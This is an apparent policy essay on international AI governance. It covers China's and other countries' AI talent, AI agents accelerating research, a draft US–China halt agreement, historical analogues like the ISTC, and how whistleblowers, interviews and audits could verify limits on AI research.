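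The documents prove that distillation is common, but not how good the models would have been without it. Distillation alone is unlikely to explain everything. AsiaOne notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Barnett found that DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations catalogued for its V3 model, although companies tend to cite their own work, which may inflate the count. Distillation also wouldn't explain how V3's designers made training so cheap, because a model's answers don't reveal how its developers arranged the calculations across their chips.

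If the American official is right, China's researchers are better at following others' advances, and worse at making their own, than the conference counts suggest. The Shanghai researchers raised a similar concern about their own field, warning that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. The crackdown on distillation, which Ahmed partly blamed for China's lag, may test this, but chip controls tightened at the same time, so the effects of the two will be hard to separate.

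American developers also build on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. This does less to advance the frontier, because the best American models are stronger.

Greater secrecy would make it harder for developers with little compute to catch up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how such developers catch up, assumes that everyone can use improvements in algorithms, but acknowledges that leading companies may keep some to themselves. That could slow the catch-up considerably, though it would continue in the long run as long as some progress still spread.

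### Are AI systems replacing researchers?

The talent counts all assume that people do the research, but AI systems now do a growing share of it, especially the engineering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing complex code for running models.

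METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has also found rapid improvement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. They estimate that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, mostly software tasks with answers that are easy to check.

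Speeding up research tasks seems to be speeding up AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was accelerating research at one leading company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

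Agents do much worse when they have to come up with the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI had models try to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had not been exposed to the published method. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The test covered only one method, and newer models that had been exposed to it did better but did not fully match it.

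Other tests support the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes case studies in which agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful.

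The evidence of rapid acceleration is compatible with these failures. If agents instantly did half of a team's work, the team would finish twice as fast, even if people still supplied every new idea. For now, automation seems to reduce the need for people who write code and run experiments more than the need for people who decide what to try. A country's advantage from having 10,000 competent engineers may shrink quickly, while its few dozen best research leaders become more valuable because each can direct far more work.

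### Why automation favours countries with chips

AI researchers run on chips. Whitfill and Wu write the total research labour available to a company as

L = H + AK/c,

where H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute available for running AI models, c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher, and A measures how efficient the algorithms are. As AI does more of the work, the second term grows and the number of people matters less. A country with five times as much compute can run five times as many copies of the same model.

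Suppose, in the earlier example, that AI systems in the leading country do three times as much research as its people, and that AI research rises in proportion to compute. The leader then has 1 + 3 = 4 units of research labour. The other country has 1.2 times as many researchers but only 0.2 times the compute, so it has 1.2 + (0.2 × 3) = 1.8 units, or 0.45 times the leader's total.

With the three weights used before, the second country's output falls from 0.29, 0.49 and 0.84 of its rival's to 0.24, 0.30 and 0.38. As AI takes over more of the work, all three figures approach 0.2, the ratio of the country's compute to its rival's. A ratio of three to one is plausible as a measure of activity. OpenAI's researchers already used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of their own in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum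 speed*, though a day of agent work may be worth much less than a day of human work.

The example also assumes that both countries use equally good models. But the country with the better model gets more useful work from each chip, and leading companies can use their strongest models for research before they release them. A country whose models are several months ahead could therefore use them to help it stay ahead.

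Compute would limit the leader as well, and a country with few chips is at a disadvantage whether or not labour can replace compute. If it can't, a million AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that even a sudden leap in algorithms might bring only limited gains until developers had enough compute to train models that could use it. If labour can replace compute, a shortage of chips for experiments matters less, but the chips needed to run the AI researchers matter more.

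China's large number of researchers will matter most if AI agents remain poor at choosing what to study. A capable open or stolen model could also narrow the gap, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy it, while training a human expert takes years. Each copy would still need chips to run.

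## Which countries an AI agreement would need

An agreement to halt AI development can last only as long as the most capable country outside it needs to catch up. If the United States and China stopped developing more capable models, and a third country reached their level three years later and kept going, the two would have to stop that country, resume their own work or accept falling behind.

Less demanding agreements can work without most countries. A channel for communicating about incidents needs only two. A standard for testing models before release is still somewhat useful when a few countries ignore it, although companies in those countries may win customers by releasing models sooner.

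### What determines the time to catch up

Suppose the members of a halt agreement stop at models that took N operations to train (an operation is a single step of arithmetic), and the strongest holdout can manage a training run of only C operations. Each year, better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result by a factor of e, and the holdout's own computing power grows by a factor of g. The holdout catches up after

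ln(N/C) / ln(e × g) years.

The table gives the result for a holdout that starts with a hundredth of the computing power it needs.

| | Holdout's compute stays the same | Holdout's compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed falls by a factor of 3 each year | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Computation needed falls by a factor of 1.5 each year | 11.4 years | 4.2 years |

Researchers largely determine how fast algorithms improve, and money and access to chips determine how fast computing power grows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. But developers in the United States and China produced much of that progress, and a country that stayed out of the agreement would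 have to manage without them. It would also gain less from each advance if new algorithms help most at large scale, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest. Such a country would therefore probably improve its algorithms more slowly than the historical rate. A factor of 1.5 each year is one illustration of a slower rate, not an estimate.

However, a holdout could start from an open-weight model, and would need chips and researchers only to improve it. The best open-weight models were only a few months behind the closed ones in 2026, and no treaty could recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

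Cost also prevents many countries from training leading AI models. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a forecast that training one will cost $1 billion by 2027. South Korea's government could afford that, but most African governments could not.

### The draft halt agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, published the full text of a halt agreement in November 2025. It is meant to keep developers from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task, until they can do so safely. The institute believes that building it soon would probably lead to human extinction.

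An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first, though they could add others. The council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the agreement day-to-day. Even a surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the council's approval, so either country could block an inspection in its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and the threat of leaving the agreement.

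The agreement limits training by the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so training a similar model from scratch would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because better algorithms would make future models trained within it more capable.

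Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. At their theoretical top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. A run of 10^24 operations would take two years at that speed, or four at a more realistic half speed, so breaking the limit with unmonitored chips would be very slow.

This protection would not last if algorithms kept improving. If the computation needed fell by a factor of three each year, after four years the same model would take 1.2 × 10^22 operations, and the 16 chips could train it in less than three weeks. The agreement therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general AI, on training across scattered groups of chips, and on better AI chips. It allows work on specific applications, such as drug discovery.

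Countries outside the agreement would have trouble buying AI chips or the equipment to make them, because members would normally refuse to sell to them. This would slow those countries down and give them a reason to join, since members could keep using chips under supervision.

The sales ban needs the cooperation of a few countries that matter more for their factories than for their researchers. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the main producers of high-bandwidth memory, are South Korean. Taiwan's political status makes it hard to include as a formal member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan has not joined that treaty, but it accepts the treaty's inspections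 through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### How much time would a pause buy?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect the next closest developer to catch up in "a couple of years" if the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere.

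The only source cited for these estimates is Artificial Analysis's comparison of models from different countries, as of October 2025. The six-month estimate of China's lag is consistent with later ones. The estimate for third countries is much less certain. It is based on models that companies there chose to build while better American and Chinese ones were available, so it shows little about what a determined government could do.

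A halt would let that government recruit researchers who had lost their jobs in member countries, and would give it more reason to spend heavily because it could take the lead. But the government would struggle to buy chips and could no longer learn from new American and Chinese models.

Both estimates also measure only the time needed to reach the level at which the leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. Suppose American developers were three years away from it when they paused. If Chinese developers reached the American level six months later and then progressed at the old American pace, they would build superintelligence after 3.5 years, a delay of six months. If they progressed at half that pace because they no longer had a leader to follow, they would need 6.5 years, a delay of 3.5 years. A pause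 by one country could therefore delay superintelligence by much more than the lag between models suggests, although that country would give up its lead.

### Objections to the draft

One objection is that the danger may be too small to justify the agreement, which would delay the benefits of better AI, possibly for decades, and end the American lead. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Most respondents therefore gave a lower figure, and someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably reject the agreement.

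Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow if the United States and China lead, and they propose sanctions against those that refuse. If sanctions failed, members could take stronger action to disrupt a holdout's project. But using force against Russia, France, Britain or India would be extremely dangerous because they all have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. The treaty has survived those failures, but a single country that kept developing AI could defeat the purpose of a halt.

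*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a halt with three alternatives, including a US government project to build advanced AI first. It rates the risk of war as low under a halt and high under the US project. The low rating is plausible if all the major powers join the halt, but much less so if a nuclear-armed state stays out.

Critics may also worry that governments would abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This answer is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because others would see the surveillance as a definite harm and doubt the danger it is meant to prevent.

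The draft also became outdated quickly. It limits training much more strictly than the use of existing models, partly because models in August 2025 did not seem capable of advancing AI research much. By late 2026, AI agents were doing a growing share of that work. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can do a substantial share of AI research, a halt would need more invasive controls on how people use them. The halt would also be harder to maintain, because a holdout with plenty of chips could use AI agents to make up for a shortage of researchers.

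### Which other countries could hold out?

About a quarter of the researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 sample worked outside the United States and China. If the authors Carnegie could not trace were spread across countries in the same way, that would be about 6,500 people. Moonshot lists only 168 contributors to Kimi K2, and Alibaba lists 177 for Qwen3. Several countries therefore have enough published researchers for a frontier project, though few of them have experience with very large training runs.

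South Korea is the best prepared in this respect. The Carnegie Endowment found that 77 percent of researchers with South Korean first degrees worked there in 2025, a higher retention rate than China's and second only to the United States'. KAIST, a technical university, rose 12 places to become the third-largest source of top researchers. South Korea also makes memory chips and has the money to buy processors. But it relies on the United States for its defence and trades heavily with China, so it would find it hard to defy both.

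Europe has plenty of money and good universities, but its retention rate is only 60 percent. It became slightly more attractive as a place to work between 2022 and 2025, while ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford fell out of the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of leading institutions. Under a halt, the low retention rate could become an advantage for a European country that refused to join, because many European researchers in California would lose their reason to stay there and might go home.

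India could benefit from returning researchers too. Its share of top researchers fell by 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, continuing a decline that MacroPolo found in 2022, and no Indian institution is in the Carnegie Endowment's ranking. India is therefore unlikely to catch up soon using the researchers it has now. But it has many engineers and has resisted outside pressure over nuclear weapons, so countries that joined a halt could not assume it would cooperate.

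Singapore is more likely to host foreign researchers than to build a frontier model with its own researchers. The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th in the ranking, and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. But moving a company there doesn't free its Chinese founders from Beijing's control, as Manus found. The United Arab Emirates has far fewer researchers but plans one of the world's largest AI data centre campuses, so it could offer displaced researchers money and chips.

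Retention rates can't show where researchers would go after a halt, because they reflect choices people made when American and Chinese companies offered many of the best jobs. The draft agreement forbids members to fund, host or teach banned research, so researchers who wanted to continue it would have to do so in countries outside the agreement. China could use its exit controls to stop many of them from leaving. The United States can restrict the sharing of sensitive technology with foreigners, but it has no comparable system for approving travel by staff at private AI companies.

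### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

Governments faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. An estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists had worked on its missiles and its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and many lost their jobs or much of their pay. Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for keeping track of AI researchers' jobs and for offering them incentives as well as threatening penalties.

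GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how this worked at the ISTC and a similar centre in Ukraine. Scientists proposed a project, such as developing a cancer drug, and their own government had to approve it. American officials then judged its scientific merit and looked for military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. They favoured teams in which at least half the members were senior weapons scientists. The centres paid these scientists $20 to $22 a day directly into their bank accounts, when the average wage in Russia was about $4 a day.

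By 2013, ISTC projects had involved about 74,000 people and cost more than $860 million, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). That is about $11,600 per person, including equipment and other costs.

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) concluded that the centre was contributing to international security. The auditors' findings in 2001 were more mixed. American-funded projects at the two centres employed about 6,500 senior scientists in 2000, between 9 and 22 percent of the estimated total. Three quarters of them worked on the projects for four and a half months or less that year, and the auditors had no right to find out what they did the rest of the time. Four biological weapons institutes run by Russia's defence ministry never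 submitted a proposal.

The best evidence that the payments worked is Ball and Gerber's survey in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. An earlier conference paper on the survey, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that about 20 percent of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran or Syria. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to consider it, while Russian grants made no such difference.

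These results suggest that contact with Western colleagues mattered as well as money. But scientists who already felt close to the West may have been more likely to apply for its grants, and someone who says they would consider a job may not take it. The US Energy Department, which ran a similar aid programme, sponsored the research.

Auditors found that that programme had paid significant sums to scientists who didn't claim any weapons experience, and that about 15 percent of the scientists in the cases they examined were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons (Government Executive, *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists*, 2008). Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, said that by supporting weapons institutes, the ISTC had probably undone whatever good it did (Lincoln Daily News, 2011).

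Expertise also spread in ways that paying scientists in their home countries could not prevent. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe how institutions in former Soviet countries trained foreign specialists in weapons technology. In 1998 Russia closed one such course for Iranian students in St Petersburg.

The evidence suggests that the payments made some scientists less tempted to sell their skills, but it can't show how many would otherwise have done so. The ISTC also depended on Russia's consent. Russia decided to withdraw in 2010, and the Moscow office closed in 2015, when the centre moved to Kazakhstan (ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*). Schweitzer (2012), who once ran the centre, called it a "temporary fix" and had expected it to last ten years.

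A programme for AI researchers would need to reach far fewer people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, compared with tens of thousands of senior Soviet weapons scientists. But AI researchers are much more expensive. Paying each of the 5,000 $1 million a year would cost $5 billion annually, nearly six times what the ISTC spent on projects in almost two decades. Governments could afford this, and some of the researchers could do useful work on applications the agreement allows.

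AI researchers would also have more attractive places to go. A Russian physicist tempted by North Korea had to consider moving a family to a poor and isolated dictatorship, while an AI researcher might be choosing between San Francisco and Paris. The ISTC had to support people only until Russia's economy recovered, but a halt on AI might last for decades, and the reward for breaking it could grow as chips spread and the remaining steps become easier.

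### Countries with few AI researchers

Most countries are neither potential holdouts nor likely hosts for frontier researchers, but a global halt would still need many of them to take part. A foreign company can put a data centre in a country with no AI researchers, and someone there would have to check how the company used the chips. The draft requires every member to create or empower a domestic agency that stays in contact with researchers, penalises banned work and reports accidental discoveries. A country with few researchers would have little banned work to look for, but it would also struggle to staff the agency.

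Okolo and Raji argue that talented people from poorer countries move to the main technology hubs, leaving behind universities and companies that can't match the salaries or equipment abroad. Governments in those countries then have fewer experts to hire. A delegation without technical advisers may be unable to judge how a limit of 10^24 operations would affect its own universities. A health ministry that wants to use a chatbot may have to trust the developer's tests, which may not cover local languages.

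Lawmakers face a similar problem. By July 2025, about 13 African countries had introduced AI strategies or draft policies. Okolo and Raji find that one of Nigeria's AI bills calls for risk assessment but doesn't sort risks by severity or include technical specifications. More experts could help fill such gaps. Copying European rules is not always a good substitute, because governments have different priorities. For example, the African Union's 2024 strategy gives more attention to electronic waste and data centres' demand for water.

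The effects of emigration are hard to separate from those of poverty. Only 27 percent of people in low-income countries have internet access, and researchers who stayed would often lack the computing power to test a large model. Emigrants can also continue to help their home countries. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor at the University of Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso, his home country.

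### The UN scientific panel

The United Nations set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI partly to give governments with few experts a reliable source of evidence. Secretary-General António Guterres said it would allow all countries to engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Newsday). In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 members for three years, with the United States and Paraguay against (United Nations). The members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve as individuals (United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*).

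The table groups them using the countries given on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, and counts the United States with the Western group.

| UN regional group | Panel members | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 29 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 54 |
| Africa | 8 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 23 |

Africa has eight of the panel's 40 seats, a far larger share than its share of published AI research, but the Western group has nearly twice as many seats for about half as many countries. China and the United States have two members each. Counting members by nationality also hides some of the effects of emigration. Four of the eight African members are professors in Europe or North America. Eight panel members have posts at universities in the United States, but only two of them are listed as American.

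Members who work abroad may still understand their home countries' needs well, and their positions give them access to equipment and colleagues they might not have at home. But serving on the panel doesn't bring them back to advise their home governments every day.

Governments disagreed about how much control they should have over the UN's AI panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, explains that those countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted the panel to be independent of large technology companies, but four of its members work mainly for American ones.

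The panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, including human rights, child safety and the progress of AI science. In it, the panel warns that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel must report every year and can also publish shorter briefs on urgent subjects. This schedule is much faster than that of the UN's climate panel, whose assessments take six or seven years, but it leaves less time for review.

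Annual reports can help a small delegation follow a negotiation and question what larger countries tell it. They are less useful for regulating particular products, because the panel summarises existing research. A government that wants to know whether a model works safely in its hospitals still has to find someone to test it.

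## Verifying limits on AI research through the people who do it

Members of a halt agreement would need evidence that the others had stopped banned research as well as large training runs. Inspectors can search for large training runs by looking for chips. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 AI chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

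Much research needs even fewer chips than that. About half of the innovations Barnett catalogued needed at most eight H100s, half the number that the draft halt agreement would let anyone own without monitoring. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable. Chip tracking would still make it harder to test new ideas at large scale, but it would become less useful as better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed.

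Some proposals would therefore monitor researchers too. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audits by people and protection for whistleblowers alongside software and hardware checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rate researchers as harder to track than chips but easier than algorithms or data.

### How many researchers would an agreement cover?

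Estimates range from thousands to tens of millions of people, depending on whose work could lead to a breach. The table shows how Scher and colleagues reached theirs in 2025.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models name 2,708 people, and other companies publish no lists |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
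| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million | Ten companies employ 896,000 people |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has 8 million users, and the world has about 47 million professional software developers |

Scher, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, treats tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677 authors, which is in that range, though many of them do work that a halt would allow.

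These estimates are rough, and contributor lists include some people who do no research. The figure for chip companies includes everyone at Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones. Scher and colleagues think there may be only a few thousand crucial chip researchers. The people who matter most at AI companies are also a much smaller group. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

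Most researchers would probably obey a ban. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort going into it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. If the number of researchers fell by the same proportion, 200 to 2,000 out of 20,000 would continue. Even 200 could be enough for a frontier project if they worked together and had the chips, since Moonshot credited fewer people with Kimi K2.

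### Whistleblowers

Scher lists 28 measures for checking compliance with research limits. Eight are aimed at secret projects, 12 at organisations that declare themselves to inspectors, five at the use of known chips, and three at keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find a secret project.

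A whistleblower could reveal that a project existed, which inspections of known sites can't do. Baker and colleagues point out that, besides researchers, builders, suppliers, maintenance workers and finance staff might know about an undeclared data centre.

The usual model for rewarding whistleblowers is a programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. It offers them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could not simply copy this, because a government that broke the agreement might never pay a fine to fund the reward. Scher and colleagues also worry that governments would see cash rewards as paying their citizens to defect.

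Their draft instead relies on protecting whistleblowers. It would bar members from punishing them or their families, bar contracts from forbidding reports, and require members to offer asylum. A precedent is a 1992 American law that provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other advanced technology.

Past cases suggest that whistleblowers need protection. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. At least 87 percent acted partly for moral reasons, while financial incentives played a part in 27 percent of cases. The frequency of moral motives is encouraging, since many AI researchers worry about the technology. But someone who believes a secret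 project is vital to their country's defence may think it is right to keep quiet.

Whistleblowing can also be slow to stop wrongdoing. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, yet in the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years. A secret AI project could make a lot of progress in that time. These were also the successful cases, because Beri and Baker drew them from lists of notable whistleblowers, which leave out people who stayed silent and those whose reports achieved nothing. Nearly three quarters of the cases were in the United States, so the sample is a poor guide to what would happen in China.

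### How likely is a report?

Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in any year and decides independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people reports it that year is

1 − 0.99^n.

This is about 87 percent for a project with 200 people and 18 percent for one with 20. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, including 85 core contributors, so 200 is a realistic size for a frontier project.

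The 1 percent is only an assumption. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, applied a similar formula to three secrets that eventually came out and estimated leak rates of 0.0004 to 0.025 percent per person per year. Grimes deliberately kept these estimates low by counting everyone who might have known. For PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency, that meant all 30,000 of the agency's staff.

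The highest rate comes from the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests, where Grimes counted 500 staff as knowing. If only the 28 specialists in hair analysis had known, the same method would give a rate of about 0.44 percent. The table shows how much the rate matters.

| Yearly chance that each person reports | Project with 20 people | Project with 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.44% | 8% | 58% |
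| 0.025% | 0.5% | 5% |

The true rate could also be lower than these cases suggest, because secrets that come out may be leakier than those that never do.

It is also doubtful that members of a project would decide independently whether to report it. They share managers, information and often loyalties, and if one of them is punished, the rest may become afraid to speak. Suppose that in four out of five secret projects no member would report, while in the fifth each member has a 5 percent chance of doing so. The average chance per person is still 1 percent. But the chance of a report is now 20 percent for a project with 200 people and 13 percent for one with 20, so a project ten times as large is only about one and a half times as likely to be reported.

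Someone also has to act on the report. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic problems, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, but they ignored his warnings.

### Interviews

Inspectors could interview researchers who would never come forward themselves. They could ask what each had worked on and compare the answers with those of colleagues and with the employer's declarations. A researcher who knew of no breach might still mention an undeclared project.

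The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit, but officials from the inspected country must be present and can object to questions. Their presence may protect a researcher from bullying, but can also make it harder for the researcher to speak freely. The draft halt agreement would let the researcher's home country oversee the interview. By contrast, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends holding interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of safety.

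Interviews would not need an enormous staff. If 20,000 researchers each had a one-day interview with two inspectors every year, and each inspector worked 220 days, the agreement would need

20,000 × 2 / 220 ≈ 180 inspectors.

Preparation, travel and written reports could double or triple that number, but governments could still afford it. The same schedule would require about 45 inspectors for the 5,000 staff at leading AI companies and about 90,000 for 10 million people with some technical knowledge of AI. Governments could therefore interview the main researchers every year, but not everyone who might contribute to a breach.

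The main weakness is that people can lie. Scher suggests funding research into better lie detection, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing such technology because governments could abuse it. Even a fairly accurate test would flag more innocent people than guilty ones if very few had broken the rules. If 20 of the 20,000 researchers were guilty, a test that is right 90 percent of the time would identify 18 of them but wrongly flag about 2,000 others.

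### Checks inside known organisations

Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek could keep offering their existing models during a halt, and some of their permitted research might look much like banned research. Inspectors would know where to find these companies, so they could check the work directly.

Resident auditors would work inside a company full-time and could see which projects got staff and chips. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI research is harder to follow than how a reactor runs, though, and an auditor might need to be nearly as skilled as the researchers to notice a breach. The nuclear inspectors also work for their own government. But under the draft agreement, the United States and China would supply the auditors, so Chinese auditors could work inside OpenAI and American ones inside DeepSeek.

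Inspectors could also review research plans before work began. This would show them which projects came close to the limits and stop researchers from crossing them by accident. American universities already send plans for research on human subjects to review boards, and the US Food and Drug Administration reviews clinical trials. But nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. Reviews would also depend on researchers describing their plans honestly, and could delay a lot of harmless work.

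Signed statements would be the cheapest check. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different parts of a company periodically declare that no banned research is under way or planned. The precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the heads of American public companies to certify their financial reports and sets criminal penalties for false statements. A signature reveals little, but a refusal to sign would be a warning, and employees might hesitate to lie if they could go to prison for it. The threat of prison would deter them much less if their government had ordered the research.

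For known organisations, Scher expects automated checks to work better than any of these. Software could review a company's code and report only possible breaches to inspectors, which would cover more work and reveal fewer secrets. Inspectors would still need proof that the software had examined all the relevant code and that nobody had fooled it.

### Working under two legal systems

If 20,000 researchers were spread across countries like the Carnegie Endowment's sample of NeurIPS 2025 authors, about 8,100 would work in China, 6,800 in the United States and 5,000 elsewhere. Interviewing each researcher once a year would take about 74 inspectors in China and 62 in the United States, working in two languages and under two very different legal systems.

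In the United States, researchers could refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them. In China, answering could be the greater risk, because the country widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security. Researchers there would need a firm guarantee that talking to foreign inspectors would not count as spying. Chinese courts, which answer to the Communist Party, might not enforce that guarantee against the government.

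The United States and China also differ in how they protect whistleblowers, but both offer little protection to people who reveal secret government projects. American law protects employees who report financial fraud, but the United States charged Edward Snowden with espionage for revealing programmes such as PRISM. A Chinese scientist who told foreigners about a secret government project would probably face severe punishment too.

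China's exit rules, and the travel approval that some AI staff reportedly need, could stop researchers from attending interviews in a neutral country. Those who did travel might say little if their families were still in China. The draft agreement forbids members from restricting people's movement in retaliation for a report, but a government could argue that an existing travel ban was not retaliation. An agreement would therefore need an explicit right to travel for interviews.

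Baker and colleagues suggest avoiding foreign travel by having employers regularly send staff to a nearby building that inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. This would make reporting a breach safer, but a whistleblower who came under suspicion might still need to leave the country.

Inspectors would also need to follow up on a report. The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country and requires access within 24 hours, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let countries refuse a surprise inspection, but no member has ever requested one. A credible report could still matter even if it led to no inspection, because the other country might resume its own research.

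### Objections and replies

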